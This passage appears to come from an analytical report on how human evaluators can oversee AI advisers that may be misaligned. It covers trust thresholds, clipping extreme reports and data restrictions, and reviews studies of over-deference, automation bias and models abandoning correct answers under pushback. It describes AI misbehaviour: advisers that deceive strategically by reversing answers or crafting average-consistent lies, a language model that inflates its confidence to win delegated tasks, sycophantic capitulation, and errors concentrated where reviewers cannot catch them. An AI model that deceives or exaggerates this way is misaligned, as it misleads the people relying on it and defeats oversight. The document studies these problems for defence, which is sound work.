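The decision also depends on the stakes. If a correct decision is worth four times as much for a sick patient as for a healthy one, the doctor should order tests whenever the combined probability is above 0.2. She then tests the patient in the example even after clipping. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the trust region moves upwards as sick patients matter more, so she trusts high reports more and low ones less. Here it barely moves, from 0.24–0.76 to about 0.24–0.77, so nearly all of the change in her decision comes from the lower threshold.

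### How much alignment is enough

Dworczak and Smolin call the value of α above which an adviser can be worth consulting "minimal viable alignment". For yes-or-no questions, it is one half. At that value, a misaligned adviser can cancel out a truthful one by reversing every answer, which makes a "yes" equally likely whether the true answer is yes or no.

Cancelling is harder when there are many possible answers. Suppose one of a machine's ten parts is faulty. A truthful AI names the faulty part, and a misaligned one always names a sound part. If α is only 0.2, the named part is faulty 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a part chosen at random. A technician should therefore inspect the named part first, although 20% would hardly justify replacing an expensive part without looking. The minimum α in this example is 0.1. With N possible answers, the minimum is between 1/N and one half, depending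 on what the adviser knows.

Partial trust also requires a decision that a small change in belief can affect. An evaluator who can only approve or block requests, and has no evidence of their own, should trust the adviser either completely or not at all. Let G be the total gain from approving all the requests that the AI believes are good, and L the total loss from approving all those it believes are bad. Following the AI guarantees αG − (1 − α)L. Blocking everything yields zero, and approving everything yields G − L. Following the AI beats both when

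α > max(G, L) / (G + L).

Suppose 95 of 100 requests are good and approving each one gains 1, while approving each of the other five loses 4. Then G is 95, L is 20, and the evaluator should follow the adviser only if α is above 0.83. Below that, the evaluator should approve everything, because the few bad requests do little damage. If each bad request loses 100 instead, the threshold is 0.84, and below it the evaluator should block everything.

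The doctor can partly trust the AI because her own evidence varies from patient to patient, so a clipped report changes some of her decisions and not others. Evaluators who stop gathering their own evidence lose the option of partial trust. Dworczak and Smolin add that the evaluator in their model should never share private evidence with the AI. The clerk who knew about the second delivery could safely share that fact only because the system had the same aims. A misaligned system could use such a fact to choose a more damaging report.

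### Relying on the AI for some groups of cases

An evaluator can also limit what the AI sees and how many decisions it controls. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies these limits for a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Treating a patient scores 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms. The evaluator knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not how the other patient data relate to the outcome or whether the AI is aligned. The evaluator fixes the number of patients to treat in each group, and the AI chooses which ones.

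Suppose that 400 of 900 patients would benefit, and the evaluator lets the AI use any data to choose 400 of the 900. In the best case it picks the 400 who would benefit, for a gain of 400, and in the worst case it picks 400 of the others, for a loss of 400. A smaller quota reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount. With unrestricted data, an evaluator who gives the worst case more than half the weight therefore shouldn't use the AI.

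Restricting the data can make the arrangement better for the evaluator. Suppose that every group of patients the data can identify has at least a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and that the quota is 150. The best case is now a gain of 150. In the worst case, 50 of the treated patients benefit and 100 don't, for a loss of 50. An evaluator who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 values this at 3/8 × 150 − 5/8 × 50, or 25, compared with −100 for the unrestricted version and zero for treating nobody. Fudenberg and Liang prove that no other combination of data and quota is better at that weight.

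The data may show that some patients are certain to benefit, but must not identify any who are certain to be harmed, because a misaligned AI would treat them. In a group where most people benefit, the AI's job is to choose whom to leave out. There, the data may show that some patients are certain to be harmed, but must not identify any who are certain to benefit, because a misaligned AI would leave them out. The paper assumes the evaluator can set these limits at will, and leaves open which real medical data would satisfy them.

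The quota is still useful, because checking the AI's reports against known averages doesn't stop it from lying. The first version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which the 40% of patients with a certain trait benefit from treatment and the rest don't. The AI reports that nobody with the trait benefits but two-thirds of the other patients do. This matches the known average, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%. An evaluator who believed the report would treat the 60% without the trait, none of whom benefit. A quota of 40% would at least have limited the harm.

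With several groups, the evaluator should rely on the AI first where the share who benefit is closest to one half. If that share is p, they should use the AI as long as the weight on the worst case is below 1/(1 + 2|p − ½|). For the paper's three groups, that gives these limits:

| Age group | Share who benefit | Use the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.90 |
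| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 |

At a weight of 0.6, the evaluator uses the AI for the two younger groups and treats nobody over 75. Treating nobody is already the right decision for 90% of the oldest group, so the AI has little to add. Restricting the data also protects that group less, because no restriction can guarantee the treated patients more than a 10% chance of benefiting. (If gains and losses differ in size, the dividing line is no longer one half, but the reasoning is similar.)

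These limits are all above one half, so the evaluator may use the AI even while giving the worst case most of the weight. That seems more permissive than Dworczak and Smolin's rule for yes-or-no questions, but the weight isn't simply 1 − α, because the best case also assumes that the data are as useful as the restriction allows. Fudenberg and Liang consider only complete alignment or complete misalignment, and only a single round of decisions from which the evaluator learns nothing about the AI.

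### What the evaluator has to know in advance

Dworczak and Smolin assume that the evaluator knows α, and some decisions are very sensitive to it. If the report is 0.99 and the doctor's own evidence is at 0.2, she should order tests only if α is above about 0.93. Nobody can measure the alignment of a current AI system that precisely. An evaluator who is unsure of α can use their average estimate, because the score for any policy changes in proportion to α, but one who wants a guarantee over a range of values has to use the lowest.

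An adviser's good record is weaker evidence of alignment than one might hope. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models advisers who earn trust by being reliable and shows that they sometimes gain by betraying it. An α estimated from low-stakes work may therefore be too high, as with the dealer's patient opponent.

This can be a problem even if the adviser isn't hostile. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an adviser that earns a fee whenever the user hands it a task, even if it then fails. The user is unsure about both its honesty and its ability. If the user took every confident report to be honest, they would put a failure down to bad luck. The adviser could then exaggerate without losing its reputation for honesty, so complete honesty is never stable in this model.

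The researchers then put a language model in the adviser's role and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. In their calculations, its reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from handing over tasks. Most of that loss (71%) would remain even if the user understood exactly how the model exaggerated, because its reports no longer contained the information the user needed. Since the model had been given its real chances, the exaggeration came from its incentives. Evaluators should therefore estimate α under the incentives the system will have in use, which may differ from those in a test.

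The triage formula also assumes that the doctor knows how informative the AI's readings are and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If both give a probability of 0.8, the formula combines them into 0.94. But if both are reacting to the same misleading shadow on the x-ray, the AI's reading adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.8.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI whose accuracy they don't know. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person only needs to know that the AI's answers track the truth to some minimum degree. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the person can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough, or their own judgement poor enough, to make up for the shared errors. On benchmarks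 from forecasting and social science, the errors of people and language models did tend to go in the same direction. Telling the models to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't consistently remove it. So even with a truthful AI, the doctor may need to give its report less weight than the formula does.

### Is the worst case too grim?

The doctor's decision also depends on what a misaligned AI would do. If α is still 0.9 but a misaligned system reports numbers at random, a report of 0.99 is worth about 0.94. Combining that with the doctor's 0.2 gives 0.80 instead of 0.44, so she should order tests.

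With other kinds of misalignment, a doctor should discount the report more than clipping would. Suppose the developer earns money from tests, and a misaligned system reports 0.99 for everyone. If truthful systems report 0.99 only once in 100 cases, most reports of exactly 0.99 come from misaligned systems, and the combined probability falls to about 0.23. Clipping is the best policy for a doctor who can't say how the system would go wrong, but a doctor who knows something about its likely motives should use that knowledge.

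Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work with expected results instead of the worst case. They note that people already use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than it costs. On their account, handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement on values and Total Trust in the AI's beliefs. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense despite considerable misalignment, if the AI is accurate enough or has better options. But the evaluator has to estimate which decisions will come up and how the AI will handle them, which seems feasible for routine work with a long record of checked results. For a new system or an irreversible action, I would put more weight on the guarantee.

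### True reports that sound extreme

Clipping leads to worse decisions when an extreme report is true. If a truthful AI reports a 0.99 chance that a patient is sick, a doctor who clips at 0.76 makes the wrong decision about 6% of the time instead of 1%. All of the extra mistakes occur when her own evidence points strongly the other way, which is when the AI's hidden knowledge could have helped her most. A research group that clipped every extreme claim might miss a real discovery for the same reason.

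Dworczak and Smolin answer that the evaluator can escalate an extreme report to further checks, such as additional tests, a second reading or explicit sign-off by a person. A check can supply evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. Suppose the doctor's probability that the patient is sick is 0.44 after clipping, and she asks a second radiologist, who says the patient is sick. If the radiologist says this five times as often about sick patients as about healthy ones, and makes errors unrelated to the doctor's and the AI's, the probability rises to 0.80. The doctor can then order the tests even though she still doesn't trust the AI's 0.99.

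Escalating every report outside the region from 0.24 to 0.76 would mean a second reading for nearly half of a truthful AI's reports in this example. But clipping those reports changes only about one decision in forty, so the doctor can ask for a second reading only when she would decide differently using the clipped report than taking the original at face value. A misaligned AI could still waste her time by triggering unnecessary checks, so she may need a limit on how many she orders.

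She should also settle the rule before she sees the report. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who can pay for more information after hearing an AI's advice, and notes that the advice affects both what they believe and how much more they gather. A doctor who would normally have asked for a second reading might not bother after a confident report from the AI. Dworczak and Smolin likewise recommend fixing a protocol in advance rather than deciding case by case how far to trust the system.

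## Over-deference and under-deference: what evaluators do

Unlike the doctor in Dworczak and Smolin's example, real evaluators often fail to do the arithmetic correctly. Over-deference means accepting a wrong output, and under-deference means overriding a correct one. Over-deference can come from what psychologists call automation bias, a tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Under-deference can come from algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a computer less than its record deserves.

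You can't tell from an evaluator's overall accuracy whether they defer too much or too little. Suppose an AI system answers 48 yes-or-no questions and gets 36 right. An evaluator who accepts every answer adds nothing and scores 36. Another evaluator catches six of the 12 errors but overrides six right answers, and also scores 36. The second evaluator has halved the number of AI errors that get through, which could matter a lot if those errors are serious.

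### The score to beat

Accepting everything takes no effort, so it is the baseline that any evaluator has to beat. Let a be the share of the system's outputs that are right, c the share of its wrong outputs that the evaluator corrects, and u the share of its right outputs that the evaluator overrides. The evaluator's accuracy is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than a when (1 − a)c > au, or

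c / u > a / (1 − a).

If the system is right 75% of the time, an evaluator's overrides improve accuracy only if the evaluator is more than three times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If the system is right 95% of the time, the evaluator must be more than 19 times as likely to do so.

Accuracy weights both errors equally. If we instead count gains G and losses L, as in the acceptance threshold, the right-hand side becomes aG / [(1 − a)L]. When a is 75% and the loss is four times the gain, the required ratio drops from 3 to 0.75. An evaluator can therefore be less accurate than the system and still be worth having.

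### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 hard questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right (it was right 75% of the time), and revised their probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to guide their research.

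The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it, and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The research was still of some use, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated finding no evidence against the answer as support for it, including one who accepted a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

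Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and the better the search, the stronger the evidence. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a search exposes five of the 25 wrong ones. Of the remaining 95 answers, 75 are right, so confidence in each should rise from 75% to 79%, including the 20 that are wrong. But confidence in the five exposed answers drops to zero, so average confidence across all 25 wrong answers falls to 63%. An evaluator who weighs evidence correctly will therefore sometimes grow more confident in a wrong answer, but shouldn't do so on average. The participants did grow more confident in wrong answers on average, which suggests that they overrated their searches. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have tended to fail on questions where the web is also misleading.

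The list of research questions may not have been good enough to help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions on the lists would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of 67 participants, the group with the list did slightly worse than the group without it. The gap disappeared in the second wave, where participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but with only 39 people in that wave, a small difference might have gone undetected.

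Recchia's team also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if seeing GPT-4's answers pulled people's scores towards GPT-4's own, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best.

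The researchers tested only simple protocols on questions with two possible answers, and they write that their null result provides little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They also think the bias might be weaker with better protocols, or with expert evaluators who find the checking easier.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

An earlier experiment had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, people alone and the model alone each scored 57%. Together they scored 75%, compared with 66% for the model alone with the best prompting the researchers tried. On questions about a long story that participants had only five minutes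 to consult, people scored 49%, the model at its best scored 67%, and the two together scored 77%.

The experiment was small, with five participants per task, and the researchers left out one from each task because that person did far better alone than the model did. It was also easier than real oversight in some ways, since participants learned the correct answer after every question. Even so, when the combined vote on an MMLU question showed the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

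The participants may have needed little skill at judging the model. Recchia's team reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The team suggests that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

By a rough calculation, copying the model instead of guessing could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 57%. If they copy the model instead, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions too, they will score 75%. Bowman and colleagues reported these same scores. Neither the match nor the message counts prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.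 On the story questions, whose answers nobody could have known in advance, the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

The extended version of *Confirmation bias* describes a preliminary experiment in which Recchia's team used questions that few participants could answer unaided, to limit the effect of prior knowledge. The team asked 192 people four questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 69% afterwards, compared with 75% for the model alone. A second group, who first read the model's arguments for both answers, reached 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score. Offering a £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

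Each participant faced exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, so we can separate over-deference from under-deference. People got 72 of those 192 questions right, or 38%. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have overridden about 18% of the model's right answers. They therefore corrected wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they overrode right ones, but they needed more than three times the rate to be more accurate than the model.

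The 72 successes also show how people caught errors. In 20 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or did both. The researchers point out that contradictions would be much harder to find in a model that was consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

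### A hundred earlier experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

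Evaluators are mostly in that last situation, since they make decisions about systems that may know more than they do. The review is less clear about recent systems, because it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 and covers few experiments with current language models.

### Experts who disagree with the AI

Experts have a better reason than laypeople to override an AI system, because they may know something it doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients. Each radiologist saw patients' chest x-rays, sometimes with the AI's predictions, sometimes with the patient's history, and sometimes with both. The AI used only the x-rays. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as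 the correct diagnosis.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their own assessments moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Having the patient's history reduced their errors by 4%.

The radiologists had information the AI lacked, so their disagreements with it were informative. Among patients for whom the AI gave similar predictions, radiologists who hadn't seen those predictions gave higher probabilities to the patients who were sick. A perfect combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, but the radiologists combined their own information with the AI's predictions badly.

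Agarwal and colleagues estimated how they did it. In terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a patient is sick), the radiologists' final opinions were roughly

0.26 × (the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (their own opinion).

The low weight radiologists gave the AI's evidence is under-deference. But they also treated that evidence as independent of their own, though both came largely from the same x-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist looks at one patient's x-ray and estimates a 10% chance that the patient has it. The AI then reports 40%. Because 40% is higher than the 20% base rate, the radiologist takes it as new evidence of disease and, according to the formula, raises the estimate to about 16%. In the experiment, when the AI's predictions were in this uncertain middle range, radiologists raised their probabilities on average when they should have lowered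 them.

The average effect was close to zero because the AI helped when it was confident that a patient was healthy and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should leave most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction, unless training can correct these mistakes.

Over-deference was the larger problem in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of what was supposedly an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers had made 12 of the system's suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%. The radiologists saw the same images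 on which the suggestions were supposedly based, so they could add little except skill, and experience helped almost only when the suggestion was wrong.

Field studies have found more under-deference. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that used a job test to rank applicants for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test's recommendation, and might have learned something useful in an interview. But managers who overruled it more often, given similar applicants, ended up with workers who left sooner. The researchers conclude that many of these exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

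In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events. An average over all the judges would have hidden the few whose overrides improved on the algorithm.

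Algorithms don't always make better decisions than people, though. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and applies it to a randomised trial of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Giving a judge the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse.

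### Persuasive models that are always wrong

Radiologists in these experiments saw a number or a category, but people who use a language model can argue with it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether conversation helps people recognise a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

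When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an adviser that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, which was not a reliable difference. The questions were hard, and participants had little knowledge of their own to check the adviser against, so without feedback they learned almost nothing about its reliability over five conversations.

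The results suggest that people start with high trust and lower it only when they see mistakes, and evaluators often miss them. In another experiment with feedback, people followed models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. An adviser that is always wrong is unrealistic, but a model that is right 95% of the time would give people fewer reasons to lower their trust.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants could say that they didn't know. Access to AI advice made them less willing to withhold judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong and they were paid for accuracy. An evaluator who no longer feels unsure is also less likely to ask for a second opinion.

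*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an average can hide over-deference. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on tasks such as spotting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. In the results below, each human answer is the most common one among three raters.

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items, close to the 65.3% scored by Anthropic's Sonnet model. With Sonnet's three best answers in front of them, they were right on 61.7%, so the help seemed to make little difference. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 37% to 21%, while on the items it got right, their accuracy rose by seven points. A different kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split each task into parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% and lowered it on Gemini's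 errors from 36% to 22%. In both cases, people lost much of their ability to correct the model. (The researchers didn't design these comparisons to prove cause and effect, and different raters may have differed in other ways.)

### Ways to reduce over-deference

Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by showing Sonnet's three answers in random order and hiding its confidence, hoping that people would compare the answers on their merits. It didn't work well. On a test of spotting lies, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of the other two was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time.

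A common suggestion is to make evaluators record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments found this can reduce over-reliance. But participants in both *Confirmation bias* experiments and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues gave their own probabilities first and still deferred too much. None of these experiments included a group that skipped this step, so it may have helped, but it clearly isn't enough. Recording a first answer is still worthwhile, because without it nobody can tell whether the AI corrected the evaluator or led them to abandon the right answer.

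Jain and colleagues had more success by changing what evaluators saw. Their evaluators checked whether sentences written by one AI were accurate, with help from a second AI that searched the web. The researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, focusing on 280 sentences that the second AI was least confident about.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts got up to 86% right when the verdict was correct, compared with 71% for raters without help, but they did worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Other raters saw only the search results and quotations from web pages, so they could judge the evidence for themselves and had no verdict to defer to. They got 79% right when the AI's verdict was correct and 64% when it was wrong, compared with 71% and 62% for raters without help.

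People judged the 280 sentences with this kind of help, and the AI's own verdicts were used for the other 1,638. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, so here people did better than they would have by accepting every AI verdict. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to where it would fail. When Shi and colleagues used models' confidence to divide work between people and AI across a wider range of tasks, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on whichever was better alone.

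The benefit also faded after more practice. Jain and colleagues' raters had become better at the task without help, and the search results no longer made a clear difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them do significantly worse than they did alone.

### Which error is more common

Several of these studies report enough data to calculate both errors. Evaluators beat the baseline if their accuracy, shown in the last column of the table, is higher than the AI's.

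| Evaluators | AI right | AI's errors corrected | AI's right answers overridden | Evaluators right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People chatting with GPT-3.5 (*Confirmation bias*) | 75% | 38% | 18% | 71% |
| Least experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 70% | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Most experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 70% | 46% | 18% | 71% |
| Raters shown three answers (Shi and colleagues) | 65% | 21% | 16% | 62% |
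| Raters given parts of a task (Shi and colleagues) | 63% | 22% | 11% | 65% |
| Raters shown only evidence, where the AI was least confident (Jain and colleagues) | 61% | 64% | 21% | 73% |

In these studies, people override 11% to 21% of the AI's correct answers and correct 20% to 64% of its errors. The second range is much wider, so good and bad evaluators differ mostly in how often they over-defer. Evaluators over-defer most when they know little about the subject, see the AI's verdict along with a fluent argument for it, and don't find out afterwards whether it was right.

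Under-deference is more common among people who have their own evidence and the authority to act on it, such as radiologists, hiring managers and judges. Some of their overrides are based on real information, but they tend to give their own opinion too much weight. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' market for AI lemons made a similar mistake when they made so many decisions themselves instead of delegating them to a system they could tell was good.

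The balance also depends on how often the AI is right. The best evaluators in the table were about three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At that ratio, overriding is better than accepting everything only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time, or about 93% if accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Evaluators would need a higher ratio with a better system, but their ratio may well be lower because the remaining errors could be harder to spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the system were right 99% of the time, most of an evaluator's overrides would then be mistaken, but the few errors they accept could still cause most of the damage.

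## Challenges that separate knowledge from error

An evaluator who can't tell whether a strange output reflects hidden knowledge or an error can ask for more evidence, but checking doesn't always help. The freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers grew more confident in the wrong answers as well as the right ones. A challenge is useful only if it tends to turn out differently for right outputs than for wrong ones.

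Suppose a right output passes a challenge with probability s, and a wrong one passes with probability f. As with a system's stated confidence, passing multiplies the odds that the output is right by s/f. Failing multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

### What a check is worth

An evaluator may face an output that is equally likely to be right or wrong, where accepting it gains 1 if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. Accepting it would lose 1.5 on average, so an evaluator with no further evidence rejects it and gets zero. A check that passes 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones changes this. Of 100 such outputs, 45 right ones and five wrong ones pass. Accepting those 50 gains 45 and loses 20, an average gain of 0.25 per output checked. The check is therefore worth up to 0.25 per output, and the evaluator should skip it if the resources it uses are worth more than that. A check that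 right and wrong outputs pass equally often is worth nothing, because the outputs that pass are no more likely to be right than the rest.

For an evaluator who would otherwise reject the output, a check adds

psG − (1 − p)fL,

provided that this is more than zero. If 22.5% of wrong outputs passed in the example, instead of 10%, the outputs that passed would be exactly 80% likely to be right. That only just meets the acceptance threshold, so the check would be worthless even though it had raised the probability from 50% to 80%. At these stakes, it also matters more to stop wrong outputs than to let right ones through. Cutting f from 10% to 5% adds 0.10 to the value of the check, while raising s from 90% to 95% adds only 0.025.

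The value also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. For the original check, it peaks at the acceptance threshold.

| Probability of being right beforehand | Best result without the check | Best result with it | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the top row, an output that passes is only 69% likely to be right, so the evaluator still rejects it. In the bottom row, an output that fails is 92% likely to be right, so the evaluator still accepts it.

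A check may catch honest errors but miss misaligned outputs. In an earlier example, an output was 85% likely to be right, 14% likely to be an honest error with a loss of 4, and 1% likely to be misaligned with a loss of 100. Suppose the check stops nine in ten honest errors, but a misaligned system anticipates it and always passes. Accepting whatever passes is then worth 0.765 − 0.056 − 1.00, or about −0.29, so the evaluator should still reject everything. If the check also stopped half of the misaligned outputs, accepting whatever passes would be worth about 0.21.

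### Asking "are you sure?"

The easiest challenge is to ask the model whether it is sure. This works only if the model changes wrong answers more readily than right ones, and some models change both. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

Contradicting the model can be worse. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the user replied "You are wrong!" to every answer, right or wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 93 of its 131 right answers and corrected only 11 wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped 30 of 133, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro dropped 14 of 169. All three have since been replaced, but models still differ. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct student solutions to problems about trusses, the frameworks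 of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. The student insisted that the work was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed. On problems that each model had solved by itself, the models rejected the correct work in 1.6% to 50% of cases.

Other models defend whatever they said first. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) followed 81 wrong answers that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had repeated when asked again. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. But the model also abandoned many right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one. So if an evaluator includes their own answer in the challenge, the model's agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right.

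Tran also let the model abstain, which better separated the errors it had repeated from the right answers it had repeated. It abstained on 94% of those errors and 62% of those right answers. If the two groups were equally large, an answer it still gave would be about six times as likely to be right as wrong. But most of the right answers are lost. At even odds and the usual stakes, this check would be worth only 0.07.

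How much the model can write before its final answer also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested four small open models on MMLU, the exam questions described earlier, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited some replies to 96 tokens (pieces of words) and others to 1,024.

| Model, test and reply | Right before | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Right after |
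|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, full | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, full | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge, full | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 75.4% |

With full replies, the Qwen models improved by more than chance would explain. (The falls in the first and last rows could be chance.) If a is the share of answers that were right beforehand, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers dropped, asking helps when

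a < c / (c + k).

For OLMo-2 on the science questions, the limit is 74%, slightly below its starting accuracy. A better model has more right answers that it could change to wrong ones, so the same tendencies to change answers can make the question useful for a weak model and harmful for a strong one.

Lee's models corrected far more errors than Tran's. Tran asked for short facts, and reasoning cannot supply a fact that a model never learned, though it may expose a slip in an exam question. Even so, an answer that Qwen3-4B kept after a full reply was right roughly 75% of the time, up from 66% but still below a threshold of 0.8. Evaluators should also read the final answer and ignore any apology before it. OLMo-2 conceded the user's point at the start of 80% of its full replies to the MMLU questions but dropped only a fifth of its right answers.

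### Reasons, related questions and predictions

Asking for reasons helps only if wrong answers are harder to justify than right ones. A general explanation is usually just as easy to give for a wrong answer, so a programmer whose AI agent deleted a lock should ask for something a mistaken agent couldn't supply, such as the line in the settings file that makes the lock unnecessary. If the agent is right, the programmer can find that line in the file without judging how persuasive the explanation is.

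Long justifications are harder to test. If one step of a 40-step argument is wrong, an evaluator who checks 10 steps at random will miss the error 75% of the time, so passing this check multiplies the odds that the argument is right by only 1.33.

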